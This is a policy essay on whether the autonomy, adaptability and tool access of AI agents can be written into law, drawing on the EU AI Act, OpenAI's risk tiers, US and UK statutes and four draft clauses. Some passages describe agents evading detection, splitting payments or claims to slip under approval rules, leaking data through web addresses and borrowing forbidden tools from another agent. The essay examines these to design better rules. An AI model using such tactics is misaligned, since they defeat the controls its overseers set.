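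The predictions would be more precise if they named the components involved. A system needs skill at complex goals and some adaptability to get around a ban by persuading a person to carry out the forbidden action, so the coding agent is a greater concern than the ad bidder. But a system can also be hard to shut down because people depend on it. Shavit and colleagues compare one such case to the banking system, which nobody could switch off without very significant costs. If thousands of websites came to depend on the ad bidder for their income, it could become just as hard to switch off, even though its scores stayed the same.

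## Which dimensions can be written into law

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each given reasons for not copying their lists straight into law. Shavit and colleagues attach open questions to their practices, and a legislator would have to answer many of them in the first draft of a statute:

- How much testing is "sufficient" before someone puts an agent to work?
- Which tests should the model developer carry out, and which the system deployer?
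- When does a user who ignores the intended conditions of use become responsible for the harm?
- Should the need for human approval depend on how reliable the model has proved at the task?

They don't give a fixed answer about who should bear a duty. For example, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent for medical diagnosis, but on the company when it sells the agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool. They are firmer that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. A court could apply that principle without measuring how agentic the system was.

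Microsoft calls its revised taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It wants engineers to ask, for each failure, whether and when it could occur in their system and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. An inspector could confirm that a company had asked these questions, but couldn't tell from the taxonomy alone whether the answers were right.

Anthropic suggests that standards bodies such as NIST, the US government's standards institute, maintain shared benchmarks to fill the gap in standard tests for prompt injection. Until they do, a statute requiring agents to "resist prompt injection" would leave each company to choose its own test and judge whether it passed.

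### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, already mentions autonomy in its first definition. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has amended the Act since 27 July 2026, changed other parts of Article 3 but not this definition.

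The Act also uses "deployer" differently from OpenAI. OpenAI would call the seller of the expense-filing agent a deployer, but under the Act the seller would usually be the provider. The Act's deployer is whoever uses the system in a professional capacity, in this case the employer. The rest of this discussion uses the Act's terms.

A system needs only a little autonomy to meet the definition, even though "varying levels" suggests a scale. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require only "some reasonable degree of independence of actions". A system qualifies even if a person supplies every input, as long as it produces the output itself and nobody specifies that output exactly. The condition excludes only systems that run solely under full manual control. A spam filter therefore meets it, and so does the expense-filing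 agent, whether the employee approves every claim or none.

Inference distinguishes AI from ordinary software more than autonomy does. The Commission's guidelines exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, along with some traditional methods of mathematical optimisation. A script that pays every invoice in a folder each night needs no human involvement, but it probably isn't an AI system under the Act because it only follows fixed rules. A chatbot is an AI system even though it waits for a person to type each question.

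Adaptiveness has even less effect on the Act's scope. The Commission takes it to mean self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use, so the same input may later produce a different result. Under the Act's definition, a system "may" be adaptive but doesn't have to be, so no company has to measure adaptiveness to find out whether the Act applies. It would also be awkward to measure in agents with memory. If the expense-filing agent stores the hotel cap after one trip and flags a bill on the next, its behaviour has changed without any change to its model. The Commission also describes self-learning as finding patterns beyond the training data, and storing a hotel cap hardly fits that description.

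Under the Act, a later change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose. An assessor can compare the change with the provider's documented plans without scoring the system's adaptability.

CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, describes a conflict between two aims behind the definition. Legislators wanted it to be flexible enough for future technology and clear enough for companies to rely on. The Commission chose flexibility when it wrote in its guidelines that the definition should not be applied "mechanically". These guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

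### Purpose decides which systems are high-risk

The Act's most detailed duties for AI systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do, not on how autonomous it is. An agent that ranks job applicants falls within a listed area, employment, but one that books meeting rooms does not.

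Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that high-risk systems must have human oversight, so an employer couldn't avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve every ranking. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a minor role, such as a preparatory task, but that exemption depends on the system's part in the decision, not on how closely someone watches it.

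A rule based on purpose is hard to apply to general agents, which have no single purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this problem. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

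An agent for "help with office work" could therefore be high-risk, because office work includes hiring. A broad purpose makes an agent's tools easier to justify, but under the Commission's draft it also brings more duties, so providers have a reason to be specific. Arthur Cox adds that the draft treats complex and agentic systems as a whole, which should stop a provider from splitting the ranking agent into several harmless-looking ones.

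Under Article 14, oversight measures for a high-risk system must be commensurate with its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A provider whose agent works overnight unattended would be expected to do more than one whose agent waits for instructions, but the Act doesn't specify how many checks each level of autonomy requires. The provider must choose the measures and justify them to the authorities.

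### Words for autonomy, a number for computation

The EU comes closest to grading agency in its rules for general-purpose models, which underlie most agents. The rules place extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission can decide that a model belongs in that class. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's ability to adapt to new and distinct tasks, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be "decisive". Neither the annex nor those answers specify how much autonomy, or which tools, would be decisive.

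The other route into the class uses a numerical threshold. Under the text in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The provider can argue against the classification.

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, using a common approximation:

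training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens the result is 0.9 × 10^25, which is below it.

| Provision | Criterion | What it decides | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1) | Autonomy | Whether something is an AI system | Some reasonable degree |
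| Article 3(1) | Adaptiveness | Nothing by itself | None needed |
| Annex XIII | Adaptability, autonomy and tools | Part of the Commission's decision on systemic risk | Not stated |
| Article 51 | Computation used in training | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | More than 10^25 operations |

The training-computation threshold is precise, but it doesn't measure agency. The same trained model, GPT-6 Astra, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, so training computation couldn't have predicted the difference. Training computation also becomes a worse guide to capability over time, as developers learn to get the same results with less of it. Article 51 allows for this by having the Commission update the threshold when necessary. A threshold for autonomy would need updating too, but nobody could say by how much without a unit for measuring autonomy.

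Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider can't tell whether its model meets this standard by testing that model alone, because the standard depends on what competitors have released. Most providers can use the computation figure instead of making that comparison.

### The Code of Practice and OpenAI's risk tiers

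The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter lists autonomous operation among the capabilities a provider should consider, and access to tools and the level of human oversight as other possible sources of risk. The Commission cites these passages as the ones that deal with autonomy and agentic use. They list what to examine in a risk assessment but set no maximum for any of it, and the provider defines its own risk tiers.

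OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the tiers that one provider chose. The document serves as OpenAI's public summary under the Code and as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Autonomy appears mainly in its tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | Ability to do the work | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but well below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
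| 2 | Has about the same impact as an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works autonomously for "extended, sustained periods" | Monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI doesn't define an "extended" period, so one assessor might require a day and another a month. The tiers also combine abilities that don't necessarily improve together. If a model could complete a month-long engineering project alone but was poor at hiding what it does, its tier would be unclear from the table. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from risks related to AI self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially. Because the tiers compare models with human experts, they roughly measure goal complexity as much as independence.

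OpenAI mentions tools in its highest tiers for cyberattacks and biological threats. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, with tools attached, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The top biological tier similarly describes a model that could make a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment. In both cases, OpenAI judges the model by what it can do with tools. Giving a model another tool moves it up a tier only if it can then do more harm.

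So neither autonomy nor tool access becomes a numerical threshold, though OpenAI does attach numbers to outcomes. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. OpenAI also runs tests with performance levels set in advance, but it makes the final decision about a tier through a "holistic judgment" that considers other evidence. A regulator could check whether OpenAI had followed this process, but couldn't work out a model's tier from the wording of the table.

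### Statutes that ask whether a person took part

The Commission states that "AI agent" has no legal definition in the EU and that agents are not a separate category under the Act. It thinks the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, though it describes its thinking as preliminary.

The E-SIGN Act, a US federal law passed in 2000 to make electronic signatures and contracts enforceable, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual" at the time. Under this definition, a software assistant that orders a chair for an office is an electronic agent if the order is approved automatically, but not if an employee reviews it first. The definition doesn't depend on how capable the program is, so it also covers the checkout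 software of an ordinary online shop.

The E-SIGN Act defines an electronic agent partly by whether it acts without review by a person. This definition works partly because it has few legal consequences. Under the Act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person bound by the contract. Companies therefore have no great incentive to argue about whether an employee really reviewed an order, but they would if the same definition decided whether they needed a licence.

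California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, attaches more serious consequences to similar words. The catastrophic risks that large developers must address include a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The statute doesn't define meaningful oversight, which is hard to judge if an employee approved the act without reading the request. As in the EU, the numerical thresholds apply to other criteria. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage.

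Another Californian statute makes it unnecessary to measure autonomy in some lawsuits. As of January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule prevents companies from blaming the AI system, as Shavit and colleagues wanted, but doesn't settle how the developer, seller and user should share the damages.

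### When a car travels "autonomously"

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than any of these laws in turning independent execution into a legal test, though only for vehicles. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment, not an individual, controls its motion, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving.

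The Act sets a separate requirement for how well the vehicle drives. To satisfy the "self-driving test", it must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and must be capable of doing so safely and legally. The British test therefore separates reliability from supervision, whereas OpenAI's independent execution combines them. A car that crashes repeatedly while nobody watches the road is travelling autonomously, but it fails the test. If an attentive driver were supervising it, it would not be travelling autonomously, however well it drove.

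In the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, with no number attached. The government has to publish principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A manufacturer couldn't be certain from those words alone that its car would pass, but under the Act's authorisation procedure, the government decides whether a vehicle meets the test before anyone may use it as a self-driving vehicle. A company can therefore get a definite answer under a fairly vague standard if an authority has to decide before release.

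Several features of driving make this workable:

- Driving is one activity. Control of a vehicle means control of its motion, whereas an office agent might write a letter, delete a folder and pay a bill within a minute.
- "Immediate intervention" has a natural meaning on the road, where a driver has seconds to react. An agent can complete a bank transfer before anyone could stop it, or sign a contract whose cost becomes apparent a year later.
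- Traffic law already says what counts as an infraction, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. No single code covers tax returns, hiring and office leases, and there is no careful and competent human who does all of them.
- The government can authorise a vehicle for particular places and circumstances, such as motorways. A general agent's user may give it an entirely new kind of task tomorrow.
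- Each authorised vehicle has a designated company that is responsible for how it drives itself. An agent may combine one company's model with another's harness and tools from a dozen more.

The monitoring condition is also harder to apply to office work. An employee who watches each step of the expense job, ready to stop it, is monitoring it, while one who starts the job and leaves the building is not. But an employee who leaves the agent's window open behind a spreadsheet, or who supervises thirty agents at once, may or may not be monitoring. That depends on the employee's attention and intentions, which the agent's log doesn't record.

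Even with these advantages, self-driving cars have taken a long time to reach the road. Shavit and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the difficulty of testing reliability in conditions nobody anticipated, and they expect a similar problem with agents. A legislator could reduce the problem by applying the British approach to one activity at a time. An agent that only issues refunds for a shop performs a single task under written rules, and its error rate can be compared with that of human clerks.

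### Four draft clauses

The following clauses are illustrations, and no legislature has proposed them. Each tries to put one dimension into a single plain sentence:

- Goal complexity: a provider must obtain an independent safety assessment before it releases an agent that succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.
- Adaptability: an agent that meets a situation its provider did not foresee must stop and refer the matter to a person.
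- Independent execution: a provider must not let an agent work while no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, unless a regulator has authorised it for that kind of work.
- Limited powers: a deployer must list every tool, account and data source an agent can use before it starts work, and must make it technically impossible for the agent to use anything else.

A usable clause has to let a company know in advance whether it complies and let a regulator check. A company also shouldn't be able to avoid the duty through a redesign that leaves the danger much the same.

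#### Eight hours of skilled work

A company couldn't reliably tell whether the goal-complexity clause applied to it. The clause doesn't specify which tasks or which skilled person to use, and METR's time horizons show that both can change the result greatly. Measurement error adds further doubt, since even under METR's standard method, the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was too wide to establish that its horizon was above eight hours.

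A regulator could make the clause clearer by adopting an official set of tasks. If it published the tasks, developers could train their models on the answers. If it kept them secret, developers couldn't run the test themselves and would have to submit each agent for examination, much as manufacturers do with self-driving vehicles. The regulator would also have to keep writing longer tasks as agents improved.

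A provider could also easily escape the clause by submitting its agent with a poor memory setup and releasing it with a better one the following month. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later improvements to the software around it may reveal more. A regulator could require a new test after every such change, but that might mean testing a popular agent every week. The eight-hour figure would work better as a trigger for closer review, like the EU's computation threshold, than as the test of whether a legal duty applies.

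#### Situations nobody foresaw

The adaptability clause is the weakest of the four. A provider can't list the situations it has failed to foresee, so it can't test whether the agent stops in them. To prove a breach, a regulator would have to establish what the provider's staff had foreseen. The provider could evade the clause by writing in its manual that the agent "may encounter errors of any kind" and then claiming to have foreseen everything.

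A better version, modelled on the EU's approach to substantial modifications, would require the agent to stop whenever another system rejected its action, unless the provider's documentation set out a response to that type of rejection. The company could check this beforehand. A regulator could submit a hotel bill above the nightly cap and compare what the agent did with the documentation.

However, the agent would then stop for every mistyped date that the provider forgot to mention. An agent would comply if it split the hotel bill into two claims before the system rejected anything. The revised clause is useful for regulating how an agent handles errors, but it does very little to address how well the agent adapts.

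#### Work that nobody is watching

A provider can easily establish whether a regulator has authorised its agent, but it is much harder for either of them to know whether customers are watching the screen. A provider could exploit this without changing the product, by telling users in its terms of service to monitor the agent at all times.

A legislator could treat an agent as unmonitored if the provider designed or advertised it for use while the user is away. This would clearly cover an agent that runs on a timer at night, or one advertised as sending a message when the job is done. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and the European Commission's draft guidelines offer partial precedents. The Act restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. Under the guidelines, a provider cannot rely on a disclaimer that its own promotion contradicts.

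That version covers what the product permits, which an inspector can see, rather than what each user does. It still requires the regulator to sort an agent's tasks into types and decide which are safe without supervision, and that could be an endless job for a general agent.

A legislator could require human approval for one specified action. For instance, a person might have to approve the recipient and amount before an agent pays anyone more than €1,000. The company can build that step, and the regulator can compare the approvals with the bank's records. An agent could evade the rule by making two payments of €600, so the clause should add together all payments to the same recipient within, say, 30 days. Approval of a general plan wouldn't be enough unless the plan named the recipient and amount. But the rule would cover only payments, not independent execution as such, so it wouldn't affect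 an agent that worked alone for a month without spending any money.

#### A list of powers

The limited-powers clause does best on the first two tests. A deployer can list what the agent may use, try to make it use something else, and correct the settings before work begins. A regulator can repeat the attempt. Neither needs to know how intelligent the agent is or whether anyone was paying attention.

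A deployer could most easily evade the clause by listing a web browser or a command line, since either can replace hundreds of other tools. It could also give the forbidden tool to a second agent that the first can ask for help. The clause could close both gaps by requiring the deployer to list the websites a browser can reach and to include the powers of any agent the first can instruct. The EU draft similarly treats agentic systems as a whole.

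The stricter wording would suit the expense-filing agent, which needs only a few sites, but it would seriously burden a research agent that has to follow links across the open web. A legislator might let such an agent read any page and restrict only where it can send information. But a request to read a page can itself carry information, because an agent can include private data in the web address it asks for. The deployer would need software that inspects those requests, and the regulator would have to test that software too.

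A complete list of powers can still include unreasonable ones. A deployer could list access to the company's main bank account and still comply. To prevent this, legislators would have to limit each power separately, for example with a spending cap. A cap of €1,000 might be too low for an airline's purchasing department and far too high for a pensioner's shopping assistant, so the law would probably need different caps for businesses and consumers.
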